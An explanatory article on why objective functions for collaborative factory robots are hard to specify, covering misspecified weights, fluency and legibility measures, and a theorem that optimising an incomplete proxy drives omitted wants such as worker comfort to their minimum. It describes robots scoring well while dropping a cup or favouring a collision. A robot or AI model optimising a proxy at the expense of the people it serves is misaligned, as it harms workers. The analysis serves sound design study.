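# Why it is hard to write an objective function for factory robots that work with people

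## Factory robots that work near people, and what an objective function does

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools in a factory. Traditionally it works behind a fence that keeps people out of its reach. In installations called collaborative applications, people may be in the robot's working space while it runs. Cobots, the robots designed for these installations, made up 10.5% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023, according to *How robots work alongside humans*, a summary by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. The IFR's *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) put the 2019 share at about 4.8%.

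An engineer can set the arm's motion in advance or have software work it out. To compare possible motions, the software needs an objective function, which is a formula that gives each possible behaviour of the robot a score. Engineers call it a reward function when higher scores are better and a cost function when lower scores are better. The intended objective is what the designer and the workers actually want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The formula in the robot's software is the written objective, which stands in for the intended one. The written objective is misspecified if it differs from the intended one in a way that gives the best score to a behaviour nobody wanted. Misspecification is hard to avoid when people are within the robot's reach.

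### Taught paths and planned motion

The simplest way to program an arm is to show it the path. A worker guides the arm by hand from point to point, which the IFR calls lead-through teaching, or programs it through a tablet. The controller stores the path and replays it every cycle, so nobody writes an objective function. The worker weighs safety against speed while teaching the path, steering the gripper clear of a colleague's head even if that route is slower, then watches the result and corrects it. But the path fits only the situation in which the worker taught it. *Lightweight robots in manual assembly* (Bauer, Bender and colleagues, 2016) describes an automotive station where a robot assembles 12 kg dual-clutch gearboxes. When a new part arrives that has no robot program yet, a worker can take over the assembly.

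A robot on a fixed path can still react to people by slowing down, stopping, or giving way when someone pushes it. But Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that the robot returns to its original path once the person lets go, because the push hasn't changed its plan.

Other robots produce their own motion. A motion planner takes the current positions of the arm, part and worker, compares candidate motions and picks the one with the best score, and it can repeat this when the worker moves. In reinforcement learning, the software tries many movements, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that scored well. In both cases, somebody has to supply the formula for the score. The method in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015), which covers skills such as fitting a part into its slot, requires a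 cost function that defines the task. The paper reports that the shape of one term in this function had a large effect on the final behaviour.

So only a robot that plans or learns its motion pursues an objective function while it works, and writing one gets harder as factories move from taught paths to planned and learned motion. That move is at an early stage. In 2020 IFR considered real-time response to a worker, such as turning the gripper to match the angle at which the worker presents a part, the most technically challenging kind of application. It thought such applications unlikely to appear soon in most of manufacturing, which depends on precision and repetition. In a later summary, IFR reports that cobot makers are developing machine-learning systems, but it still places real-time response in the future.

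### How closely people and robots share the work

How a robot gets its motion is one matter, and how close people come to it is another. Bauer and colleagues sorted 25 applications in German industry by what worker and robot share. With a factory example for each, the main grades are:

- Fenced cell: the robot works in a cage and people stay out. Car-body production, which carmakers have already automated, is the familiar case. IFR expects the fence to remain the preferred choice wherever speed and absolute precision come first.
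- Shared space at different times: at a machine builder, a robot tightens the 30 to 36 screws of a gearbox housing, each to 104 newton-metres. It starts when the worker touches it. Meanwhile the worker loads a second table and sets the next screws in place.
- Shared space at the same time: at a demonstration station for valve modules, a robot stacks the three parts of one module while the worker screws another together in a separate fixture.
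- Joint work on one part: at a car-industry station under test in real production, a worker brings in the gearbox with a lifting device while the robot holds the engine steady and turns it so that the shaft slides in. A second worker used to do the holding.

Bauer and colleagues place coexistence, in which people and robots have separate areas but no fence, between the fenced cell and the space shared by turns. Sources define these terms differently, so it is safer to describe what the person and robot share than to rely on the label. On OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, coexistence means that people and robots share a space but not a task, as when a worker passes a delivery robot in a hallway. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) uses a scheme that counts any simultaneous work in a shared area as collaboration,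 whereas Bauer and colleagues keep that word for work on the same part.

The IFR's infographic *Collaborative Robots* adds a top grade, responsive collaboration, in which the robot adapts to human movements in real time. This grade concerns how the robot's motion is produced, which is connected to how closely the robot and worker share a task. If they take turns, a taught path is usually enough, because the worker is elsewhere when the arm moves. If they handle the same part together, the arm's best motion can depend on where the worker's hands are. *Redefining End-of-Life* (2026), a review of robots that take apart discarded electronics, says that full collaboration requires real-time motion prediction and recognition of what the person intends. The more closely a robot and worker share a task, the more likely the factory is to need planned motion, and therefore an objective function.

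### The vocabulary of a handover

At one station in the German study, a robot picks coolant tanks, each under 1 kg, out of a large container and hands them to a worker on a car assembly line. Bauer and colleagues describe the goal as handing over the right tank at the right time in an ergonomically correct way. Suppose an engineer wants planning software to produce this handover.

A state is a description of the scene at one instant: the arm's joint angles and speeds, the tank in the gripper, the position of the worker's hands. An action is what the controller commands next, such as the torque at each joint. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from picking up the tank to letting it go. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, so that the robot can carry on when the worker does something unexpected. A feature is a measurable quantity that enters the score, such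 as the time taken, the distance to the worker's head or the height at which the tank arrives. A weight is the number that fixes how much a feature counts against the others. The usual objective function is a weighted sum:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × f₁(trajectory) + w₂ × f₂(trajectory) + … + wₙ × fₙ(trajectory)

Here each f is a feature and each w is its weight. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) describes a version in which the software adds up each feature over the time steps of the trajectory, counting later steps less, and the robot follows the trajectory with the highest total.

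An objective function can be a very short sum. Chen (2023), in *Open Problems and Modern Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviews a simulation in which an ABB industrial arm had to reach a target without hitting a human arm. The basic score had two terms, one for risk and one for the task. The experimenters chose the weights by hand and tried ratios of 1:1, 2:1 and 1:2. Chen remarks that it remains unclear which weighting is best.

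The weight given to clearance can change which route the planner chooses. Suppose it can move the tank by a direct route, which takes 3 seconds and passes 0.2 m from the worker's head, or by a detour, which takes 5 seconds and stays 0.6 m away. A route loses one point per second and gains w points per metre of clearance. The direct route then scores 0.2w − 3 and the detour scores 0.6w − 5, so the planner chooses the detour only if w is greater than 5.

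Because the worker's movements are uncertain, the engineer cannot simply score one fixed trajectory, so roboticists write such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step, usually with a discount on later rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. In the handover, the probabilities describe how the arm and the worker will move. The arm moves almost exactly as commanded, but the worker may reach for the tank, turn away for a bolt or step closer. Each step carries a small penalty for the time it takes and for closeness to the worker's head, and the step that puts the tank in the worker's hands brings a large reward. The solution is the policy with the highest expected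 total reward. This assumes that the robot has the right weights. Losey and colleagues assume that it does not. In their model, only the human knows the weights, which differ between users and can change from task to task and even from day to day.

### Three causes of bad behaviour

When a robot working near people does something unwanted, the written objective may be wrong, the software that searches for the best score (the optimiser) may have failed to find it, or the sensors may have misread the scene.

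Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, separates the design of an objective from its optimisation, and gives the example of a robot that learns to bring a person a cup of water and then drops it. If the formula gives one point when the cup reaches the person and has no term for a smooth release, a robot that then drops the cup still gets the full score.

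An optimiser can fail without causing a collision. In the simulation that Chen reviews, four learning methods all avoided a collision, but the time the arm spent inside the 0.1 m safe distance differed between them. The learning method evidently matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the best-performing method also added a learned term to the reward.

*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes human signals as inherently noisy and notes that gesture recognition still has trouble with differences between users, surroundings and cultures. If the camera places the worker's hand 20 cm too far to the left, the tank will arrive 20 cm too far to the left, no matter how good the formula is.

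An engineer with a full recording of the event can usually tell these causes apart. The engineer first uses the written objective and the true positions to score the motion the robot made and the motion people wanted. If the unwanted motion scores at least as well, the objective is at fault. If the wanted motion scores better, the engineer repeats the comparison using the sensor readings instead of the true positions. If the unwanted motion now scores better, the cause was sensor error. Otherwise, the optimiser failed to find a better-scoring motion.

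The causes overlap. Designers often add terms to a cost function to steer the search, a practice called cost shaping, and *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* describes its cost function as both defining the task and guiding the learner. A term added only for guidance can change which behaviour scores best, so a fix for a weak optimiser can introduce a fault into the objective. A wrong formula is also the only cause that progress on the other two does not fix, because better optimisers and better cameras only make the robot follow it more exactly. Bharadhwaj observed in 2021 that most of the machine-learning community was working on optimisation.

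### Why the right formula is hard to write

The case for calling this difficult, and not merely laborious, can be put as five premises and a conclusion:

1. People want many things at once from a robot beside them, and whatever the writer leaves out of the formula has, in effect, a weight of zero.
2. The right trade-off between those wants varies with the person, the task and the surroundings.
3. Nobody can foresee every scenario, meaning every combination of layout, task stage, worker position and behaviour, and equipment condition in which the robot must act.
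4. People make mistakes when they turn what they want into features and numbers.
5. Workers respond to the robot, so the scenarios themselves shift after the writer has finished.

Conclusion: in some scenario that matters, the best-scoring behaviour will probably be an unwanted one.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. An engineer who could list all the scenarios could check the robot in each and adjust the formula until the robot behaved correctly in all of them, or until it was clear that the formula lacked a feature, though even this would be slow. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes designers who change a reward to correct the behaviour in one environment and break it in another. The researchers had people write a separate reward for each environment, then combined the rewards statistically. This took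 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all environments. It also produced 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, measured by the intended objective. Much of the trouble therefore comes from making one formula serve many situations. A factory engineer probably has a harder job than some of these participants, because in the simpler of the two tasks the experimenters showed people the exact trajectory they were to produce.

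A formula can also pass every test and still be wrong. In the invented handover, any w above 5 sends the arm round the worker's head. If a trolley is in the way and the detour takes 7 seconds, w has to exceed 10. Weights of 6 and 12 produce the same motion without the trolley, so an engineer who tests only that case cannot tell that 6 is too low. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a similar case with a robot arm, a table and a person. Weights of 0.55 on each of three features gave exactly the wanted motion in two training environments, but this did not identify the right weights. Even after another round of human feedback, the remaining candidates could not guarantee the best behaviour in all environments. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns a companion robot and not a factory arm, finds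 that its three weights typically depend on the environment, so it calls manual tuning impractical across varied real settings.

Not every error in the formula does harm. Weights of 6 and 12 produce the same motion until the trolley appears, and a constraint, a limit the robot must respect whatever its score, can keep a badly chosen motion from injuring anyone. A factory can also reduce the number of scenarios by bolting down the table, fixing the position of the parts and training the people, which is hard to do in a home. When Bauer and colleagues asked some companies how they would approach their next fenceless robot, nearly all said they would choose an application that will work, with simple requirements, no sharp parts and a reliable process. Bauer and colleagues add that coexistence, with its separate areas, may well be the right place to start. This is sound advice for avoiding the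 problem, but it means giving up the closer kinds of sharing.

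## What people want from a robot beside them

A worker who takes coolant tanks from a robot all shift wants more from it than the right tank. Research on shared workstations covers at least seven things that people want from a robot. The objective function may leave some of these out, and it represents the others only through features that stand in for them. A robot can score better on any of these features without giving workers what they want.

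- Finished work: the usual feature is task time, or the length of the robot's own path. But a robot can finish its share quickly and hold up the person. Hani Daniel Zakaria, Lengagne and colleagues (2021), in *General Framework for the Optimization of the Human-Robot Collaboration Decision-Making Process*, count it as poor collaboration when a robot slows people down or overloads them, even if the task gets done.
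- No injury: the usual feature is the smallest distance between the arm and the worker's body. Distance alone gives the same score to a padded elbow creeping past at 10 cm and a screwdriver tip racing past at 10 cm. *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics* (2022) ties the robot's maximum speed to that distance, which deals with the racing but not with the screwdriver.
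- Comfortable distance: clearance stands in here too, although a worker can be safe and still uneasy. *Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction* (2023) cites researchers who tie comfort partly to whether the person can see the robot's moving parts. An arm that passes 60 cm behind the worker's back gets the same score as one that passes 60 cm in front.
- Predictable and readable motion: the usual feature is how direct and smooth the path is. A direct path can still leave the worker guessing which of two neighbouring parts the arm is going for. Avoidance can make things worse. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a robot that changes its path and approaches can make the worker anxious, because the worker doesn't know where it will go next.
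- Little waiting: the feature is idle time, the share of the cycle in which the worker or the robot stands still. The worker's idle time is lowest when the worker never gets a pause.
- Good posture: the feature is the height and reach of the handover, or a score calculated from the worker's joint angles. A height that suits one worker makes a shorter colleague lift the tank to shoulder level, and even a good posture becomes tiring after hours without a change.
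- Fit to the individual: often there is no feature at all, because one set of weights serves everyone. Otherwise the robot stores a setting for each worker, such as a preferred distance. Dinh, Oguz and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, note that safety and comfort may differ between people and between tasks. If wants also shift from day to day, as Losey and colleagues assume, Monday's setting can be wrong by Thursday.

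Few objective functions contain all seven. Hani Daniel Zakaria and colleagues report that earlier work on the quality of collaboration put only one or two fixed measures into the reward, such as posture, time or the number of human errors. They cite a framework for evaluating collaboration that has more than twenty measures. In their method, completing the task is a constraint and the reward contains only the measure of collaboration. An engineer can therefore exchange one measure for another without rewriting the task, but someone still has to know which measure to use. They tried the method on a construction game in which a person and a robot take turns placing cubes.

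### Human-aware motion against the shortest path

The robot's path length is an attractive feature because software can calculate it exactly without observing the person. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had participants do a collaborative task with a robot under two planners. The baseline planner took the shortest path, while the adaptive, human-aware planner considered where the person was about to work when choosing the arm's path. The experimenters measured the team's timing and the distance between person and robot, and asked participants in questionnaires about safety, comfort and satisfaction.

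| Measure | Adaptive robot compared with shortest-path robot |
|---|---|
| Speed of completing the task | 5.57% faster |
| Concurrent motion (both moving at once) | 19.9% more |
| Human idle time | 2.96% less |
| Robot idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% greater |

Participants also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. The shortest-path robot did worse even on speed, which is the only advantage a short path is supposed to have, probably because its path ran through space the person needed and one of them had to stop. The experiment compared two complete planners, so its results don't show whether people were more comfortable because of the extra distance or because the arm got in their way less.

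People sometimes prefer a robot that takes longer to move but interrupts them less. In *Benefits of Multi-Objective Trajectory Adaptation in Close-Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, Chuy, Sapra and colleagues (2023) had 18 participants work in the same space as a robot but on a different task. They compared a shortest-path planner, a planner that optimised distance from the user, and CoMOTO, which balances several objectives. CoMOTO's motions took longer but interrupted people significantly less often than the shortest-path motions, and its trajectories were shorter than the distance planner's. An overwhelming majority of participants preferred CoMOTO. An objective function containing only the robot's task time would have ranked the motions differently from most participants.

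The results may differ because the tasks differ. When the person and robot depend on each other's progress, interrupting the person soon delays the robot too, which increases the task time. But a robot working on a separate task can interrupt the person without delaying its own work.

The participants in both experiments were in a different situation from factory workers. *But Where Are You Going*, a paper on mobile robots in industry, points out that people in lab studies often know beforehand that they will meet a robot and can leave at any time with few consequences. A worker on an assembly line usually can't leave that easily, so a distance that is comfortable for one session may not be comfortable for a whole shift.

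### Measuring how well worker and robot mesh

Concurrent motion and idle time are measures of fluency, which Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency*, defines as "the coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team". Hoffman uses four objective measures, which researchers can express as shares of the total task time:

- human idle time, when the person is inactive
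- robot idle time, when the robot is inactive
- concurrent activity, when both are active
- functional delay, the gap between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next, which is negative if the next step starts early

Take a 60-second cycle in which the worker is idle for 12 seconds and the robot for 18. Human idle time is 20% and robot idle time is 30%. If they are never idle at the same moment, both are active for the remaining 30 seconds, so concurrent activity is 50%. In general:

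concurrent activity = 100% − human idle time − robot idle time + time when both are idle

An engineer who puts all of these into an objective function therefore counts some of the same seconds twice.

People may not perceive fluency the way these measures record it. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Hoffman showed people videos of a simulated team. It reports that the viewers' sense of fluency correlated with human idle time and functional delay, but not with robot idle time or concurrent activity. However, the paper is inconsistent about human idle time. It first predicts from Hoffman's result that a team will seem more fluent when the human is idle for longer, perhaps because viewers like to see the human get a rest, but later cites earlier findings that human idle time has no significant effect.

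For their own test, they filmed a person working with a real robot arm, varied the timing, and had about 50 online viewers per measure rate eight statements about the team. Most ratings hardly differed between videos. The clearest effect was that viewers agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently together when the share of time when both were working rose from 28.2% to 48.8% and the share when both were idle fell from 5.1% to 3.3%. The data were about 18 times as probable if the videos affected this rating as if they did not.

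In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people sorted material with a robot, either in turns or at the same time. The participants found simultaneous work more fluent and more engaging, mainly because they spent less time idle. Human idle time seems to matter more to the person doing the work than to an onlooker. This is a problem for engineers who choose features by watching the station.

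According to HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), Hoffman reported the reliability and validity of the questionnaire behind many of these ratings but did not test whether its questions measure one quality or several (its factor structure).

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Coordination depends on timing and also on the worker knowing what the arm is about to do. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues distinguish three properties of robot motion in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Functional motion reaches the goal without a collision. Predictable motion also matches what a person who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets a person who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

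For predictable motion, their planner minimises a cost over the whole path:

C(path) = ½ ∫ (speed)² dt

Here speed means the rate at which the arm's configuration changes. The formula favours direct paths without bursts of speed. For legible motion, the planner maximises the probability that an observer would give to the true goal, averaged over the motion with extra weight on the beginning. It models the observer like this:

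P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp[V(start, goal) − C(path so far) − V(here, goal)]

V is the lowest cost of getting from a point to the goal. A goal is probable if the path so far would be part of a low-cost route to it.

Suppose two coolant tanks, A and B, stand side by side. Before the arm moves, each is equally likely to be its goal, and C is the same for reaching either one. Partway along the direct path to A, finishing the motion would add 7 to C if the goal were A and 7.2 if it were B, so the observer gives A a probability of only 55%. If the arm swings out to the far side of A, so that finishing would add 7 for A and 9.5 for B, the probability rises to 92%. But the swing raises C for the whole path, so a planner that minimises C will never choose it.

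The researchers tested all three kinds of motion with 18 participants and a two-armed robot that filled tea orders. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one in order to fetch the matching ingredients. In the test order, the two possible cups stood close together. Participants identified the right cup 33% faster with legible than with predictable motion, and they were slowest with functional motion. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. But total task time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion, because some participants guessed the cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to make sure. Legible motion had no advantage when the cups stood far apart.

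The result for functional motion is close to a worst case, because the experimenters generated several functional paths and chose the least legible one. They also suggest that functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory tasks that need neither coordination nor proximity. A worker who already knows which tank comes next gains little from an exaggerated reach. Legibility matters at a station where the robot chooses the next part and the worker has to prepare for it.

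The experiment also showed that people can misdescribe what they expected. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct one, and some called the direct motion inefficient, which it wasn't. In an online follow-up, 16 people chose which of the two motions matched their expectations, without having to infer a goal while they worked. They chose the direct motion about 70% of the time. An engineer who relied on the first questionnaire would have concluded that people expect a robot to swing its arm wide.

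### Why the list stays incomplete

The list of seven wants is incomplete. In the tea experiment, one participant called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up with the robot. Dragan and colleagues took this as a sign that people mind when the robot finishes its part before they finish theirs. None of the three planners had a term for keeping pace with the person. Besides Hoffman's four measures of waiting, Weiss and colleagues tested two that Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel had proposed in 2019: the time when both partners are idle, and the time between someone being ready to use a shared resource and the resource becoming free.

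An objective function for these robots is hard to write partly because people know much of what they want tacitly. A worker can tell when an arm has come too close without being able to state a rule for it. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Anca Dragan says that people can't write down what they want but can talk about it. She adds that a programmer can specify a robot's objective, but the person who ends up working with it may have different opinions, for instance about how close it should come.

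Experts and non-experts alike often find it difficult or impossible to list their objectives completely, accurately and in a form that planning software can use, according to Sanneman (2023) in *Transparent Value Alignment*, a thesis supervised by Shah that discusses manufacturing among other applications. For example, "hand the tank over gently" may accurately describe what a line engineer wants, but before software can use it, the engineer has to decide whether "gently" refers to the speed of the arm, the force on the hands or the moment of release.

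Bobu and Peng make a similar point about features in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), where they call hand-built ones "difficult to construct and impossible to exhaustively specify". A designer can anticipate some specifications, but not those of everyone the robot will work with. In their example, one person wants coffee as quickly as possible whatever the mess, while another cares more about spills. Bobu and Peng propose that people teach the robot its features.

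Neither work measures how many wants a designer typically misses, and "impossible" is too strong a claim for a single workstation. A cell with one task, fixed parts and a few regular workers involves fewer wants than a home does, and an engineer can add a term whenever a complaint reveals a missing want. But the complaint comes only after the robot has behaved badly, and the engineer must also choose a weight for each new term.

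### What happens to the wants the formula omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a robot whose objective function omits people's comfort will reduce that comfort rather than leave it roughly as it was.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a resource limit C prevents them all from rising without end. The robot gets a proxy, a written objective that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). It then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as the limit allows.

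Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the limited resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can look like success at first. Utility is speed + comfort, neither of which can be negative, and the station is limited to speed² + comfort² ≤ 100. The station is already at that limit, and the robot's objective function includes only speed.

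| Speed | Comfort | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The worker benefits as the robot's speed increases to about 7. Beyond that, each increase reduces comfort by more than the extra speed is worth, and the station ends up worse than it was at the start.

Utility stops falling at 10 in this example because comfort cannot go below zero. The second theorem gives two conditions under which there is no such stopping point, and optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually take utility to or below any given level, however low. First, the attainable states with at least a given utility must form a closed and bounded set, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either unattainable or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.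 Under these conditions, neither a better optimiser nor a different choice of J attributes prevents the loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem of specifying rewards to the economics of incentives, where an agent who pursues measurable targets can neglect what the employer wanted.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit a factory cell better than others. One is that everything people want from the robot draws on the same limited resource. Time and space around a workbench come close to this, since every second of detour uses up cycle time. But these wants conflict only when the station has no slack. The adaptive robot in Lasota and Shah's experiment improved both speed and separation, so the station can't have been at its limit with the shortest-path robot.

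The model's assumption of continued optimisation fits less well when a robot plans each motion separately. The planner may optimise aggressively, but only within one short movement, and the cell returns to its starting state for the next tank, so the loss of comfort doesn't build up from cycle to cycle as it does in the model. The assumption fits better when a robot keeps learning on the job for months, because each gain in speed becomes the starting point for the next.

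When an objective function leaves out something people want, how bad the result can get depends on what was left out. A worker can't wait longer than the shift. No robot cell can cause an infinite loss, but a serious injury outweighs any saving in cycle time. Limits on speed and force reduce the harm the robot can do, though a robot that obeys them can still be unpleasant to work beside.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy or switches the robot off, but factory engineers can do both. One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in a suitably written proxy is a real gain. They consider this difficult in general, because the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown. A factory can do part of it with hardware. For example, a fixture that always holds the tank at elbow height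 protects the worker's posture whichever path the planner picks.

The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste an omitted attribute for almost no gain, the best guarantee the person can get is to switch it off immediately. The prospects improve if the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain on a scored one. The person should then score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of the limited resource:

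sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Near the current state, any improvement in that proxy also improves the person's utility. At the start of the example, the sensitivity is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 for speed and 1/(2 × 9.8) ≈ 0.05 for comfort, so the engineer should score speed. At a speed of 9, the sensitivities are about 0.06 for speed and 0.11 for comfort, and the engineer should have switched to scoring comfort when speed passed 7.07. To switch in time, the engineer has to know how much the worker values comfort and notice that the formula omits it.

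## Setting the weights between speed, distance and comfort

The weights determine how the robot trades one feature against another, such as how many seconds of delay it should accept to spend one less second close to the worker. Weights that suit one moment of a shift can be wrong a minute later, and sometimes no single set of weights produces the behaviour people want throughout.

### Three scenarios that no pair of weights fits

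The station in this example is invented, and so are its numbers. A robot brings parts to a worker, and its planner picks the motion with the lowest cost:

cost = a × seconds taken + b × seconds within half a metre of the worker

| Scenario | Option 1 | Option 2 | Wanted | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker busy at the bench | direct path: 4 s, 2 s near | detour: 6 s, 0 s near | detour | b > a |
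| Worker waiting for the part | handover: 5 s, 3 s near | leave it on a table: 9 s, 0 s near | handover | b < 4a/3 |
| Worker bent over, head down | pass: 4 s, 1 s near | wait: 7 s, 0 s near | wait | b > 3a |

At the bench, the direct path has a penalty of 4a + 2b and the detour has a penalty of 6a, so the detour has the lower penalty only if b is greater than a. The handover has a penalty of 5a + 3b, against 9a for the table, so 3b has to be less than 4a for the handover to have the lower penalty. Passing the bent-over worker has a penalty of 4a + b, against 7a for waiting, so b has to be greater than 3a for waiting to have the lower penalty.

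Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let a = 1. The robot then behaves well at the bench only if b is above 1, in the handover only if b is below 1.33, and near the bent worker only if b is above 3, so no value of b works for all three. With b = 1.2, the robot behaves well in the first two scenarios but passes the lowered head, because passing has a lower total (5.2) than waiting (7). With b = 3.5, it waits, but the total for the handover rises to 15.5, so the robot puts the part on the table in front of a worker who is holding out a hand for it.

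The formula applies the same penalty to every second the robot spends close to a worker, even though closeness isn't always equally harmful. It is a nuisance at the bench, unavoidable during a handover, and dangerous near a lowered head because the worker can't see the arm coming.

Adding a new feature, seconds near a lowered head, fixes the formula. If a = 1, b = 1.2 and the new weight is c, the total for passing the bent worker is 5.2 + c, so the robot waits if c is above 1.8. The totals for the other two scenarios stay the same because the worker's head is up. But the station now needs a sensor that can tell a lowered head from a raised one, and the engineer has a third weight to set. A fixed rule that keeps the arm away from lowered heads would remove the need for the third weight, but the station would still need the sensor.

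The repaired formula also favors the handover by only a small margin. The handover scores 8.6 and the table 9, and the robot picks the lower score. If the worker takes 0.2 seconds longer to grip the part, the handover scores 5.2 + 1.2 × 3.2 = 9.04, and the robot uses the table.

### Separate weights for separate parts of the task

Instead of adding a feature, an engineer can change the weights during the task. Lavit Nicora, Ambrosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Smart Manufacturing*, split an assembly job into segments and let the user choose a behaviour for each one. When a person gets in the way, the software calculates a cost for each reaction available to the robot, such as waiting or planning a way round, and activates the cheapest:

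cost = base cost + distance coefficient ÷ distance + delay coefficient × delay

Each behaviour has its own table of coefficients. In an emergency, a fail-safe controller shuts the system down whatever the costs are.

The same method would resolve the conflict at the invented station without a new sensor. Setting b = 1.2 for the handover segment and b = 3.5 for every other segment produces the wanted motion in all three scenarios. But this works only if the user knows in advance which scenario will occur in which segment. If the worker drops a screw and bends down for it during the handover segment, the robot still uses the low weight.

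Lavit Nicora and colleagues tested their system on an assembly of four building blocks. Software emulated a worker's moving forearm, and the team also sent the commands to a real robot arm without feedback. One segment took 4.5 seconds when nothing was in the way. When the forearm blocked the path briefly, the robot waited and finished in 7.3 seconds, whereas an immediate detour would have taken 14.7 seconds. When the forearm stayed longer, waiting became the worse option after 6.8 seconds, so the robot went around it and finished in 19.1 seconds. It would have taken 21.5 seconds if it had kept waiting.

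The paper calls this the most appropriate reaction, but an immediate detour would presumably have taken about 14.7 seconds again. The delay coefficient determines how long the robot waits, and the best value depends on how long the worker will stay there.

The team also measured how clearance affects time, with 20 runs at each setting. A wider margin around the obstacle usually, but not always, lengthened the replanned motion. An engineer therefore can't assume that every extra centimetre of clearance adds the same number of seconds.

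### A cost function with its weights set to 1

*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, January 2026) uses one cost function for everything from sharing out tasks to keeping a distance. It divides time into steps called decision epochs, and the distance between worker and robot into four levels, written d. Level 0 is a collision, level 1 is the edge of the worker's normal working space, level 2 is the reach of outstretched arms, and level 3 is far enough away for the worker to fall over without hitting the robot.

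The cost is k₁f₁ + k₂f₂, where f₁ is about the task and f₂ about safety. These are the main terms of the sample version:

| The term penalises | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the worker | during a joint task | α₁ × d × worker's epochs left × robot's epochs left |
| Closeness to the worker | always | β₁ × (3 − d) |
| Closeness, adjusted for the worker's aggression and motivation | except during a joint task | three terms that shrink as d grows |
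| Idleness | while a task is unassigned | α₂, plus α₃ if the robot is idle and α₄ if the worker is |
| Unfinished work | always | α₈ × robot's epochs left + α₉ × worker's epochs left |

Smaller terms penalise low motivation, a joint task that the person and the robot haven't both taken on, and a robot busy with a less important task than the one waiting.

Some of these terms do not match the paper's aims. In the text, the penalty for an unassigned task is proportional to the task's priority, but in the sample formula, an idle robot incurs the same penalty whether the task has low or high priority. The penalty for an idle worker applies even if only the robot can do the waiting task. The paper also recommends a greater distance from an aggressive worker, but the aggression terms disappear during joint work, when the robot and worker are closest.

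Yusuf and colleagues set all the weights they list to 1, but give no values for k₁, k₂ or four of the constants in the safety part. They say they "selected roughly" the values in their case study, and warn against using them in real operations without further validation. A weight of 1 isn't neutral, because an epoch can last seconds, minutes or hours. The same weight can therefore make one level of closeness worth a second of unfinished work or an hour of it.

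The balance between the two opposing distance terms depends heavily on the weights. Suppose k₁ and k₂ are both 1. If the worker and the robot each have one epoch of a joint task left, the two terms add up to d + (3 − d) = 3 at every distance, including a collision. If each has two epochs left, they add up to 4d + (3 − d) = 3 + 3d, which is lowest at d = 0, so the formula gives its best score to a collision.

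Changing the weights doesn't solve this. During a joint task the cost is a straight-line function of d, so it is either lowest at one end of the scale or the same everywhere, and level 1, close but not touching, can never be the single best distance. A separate rule stops the simulated robot from driving into the worker by never letting its action for moving closer take it below level 1. But if the worker's own movement brings them into contact, the formula may give the robot no reason to back away.

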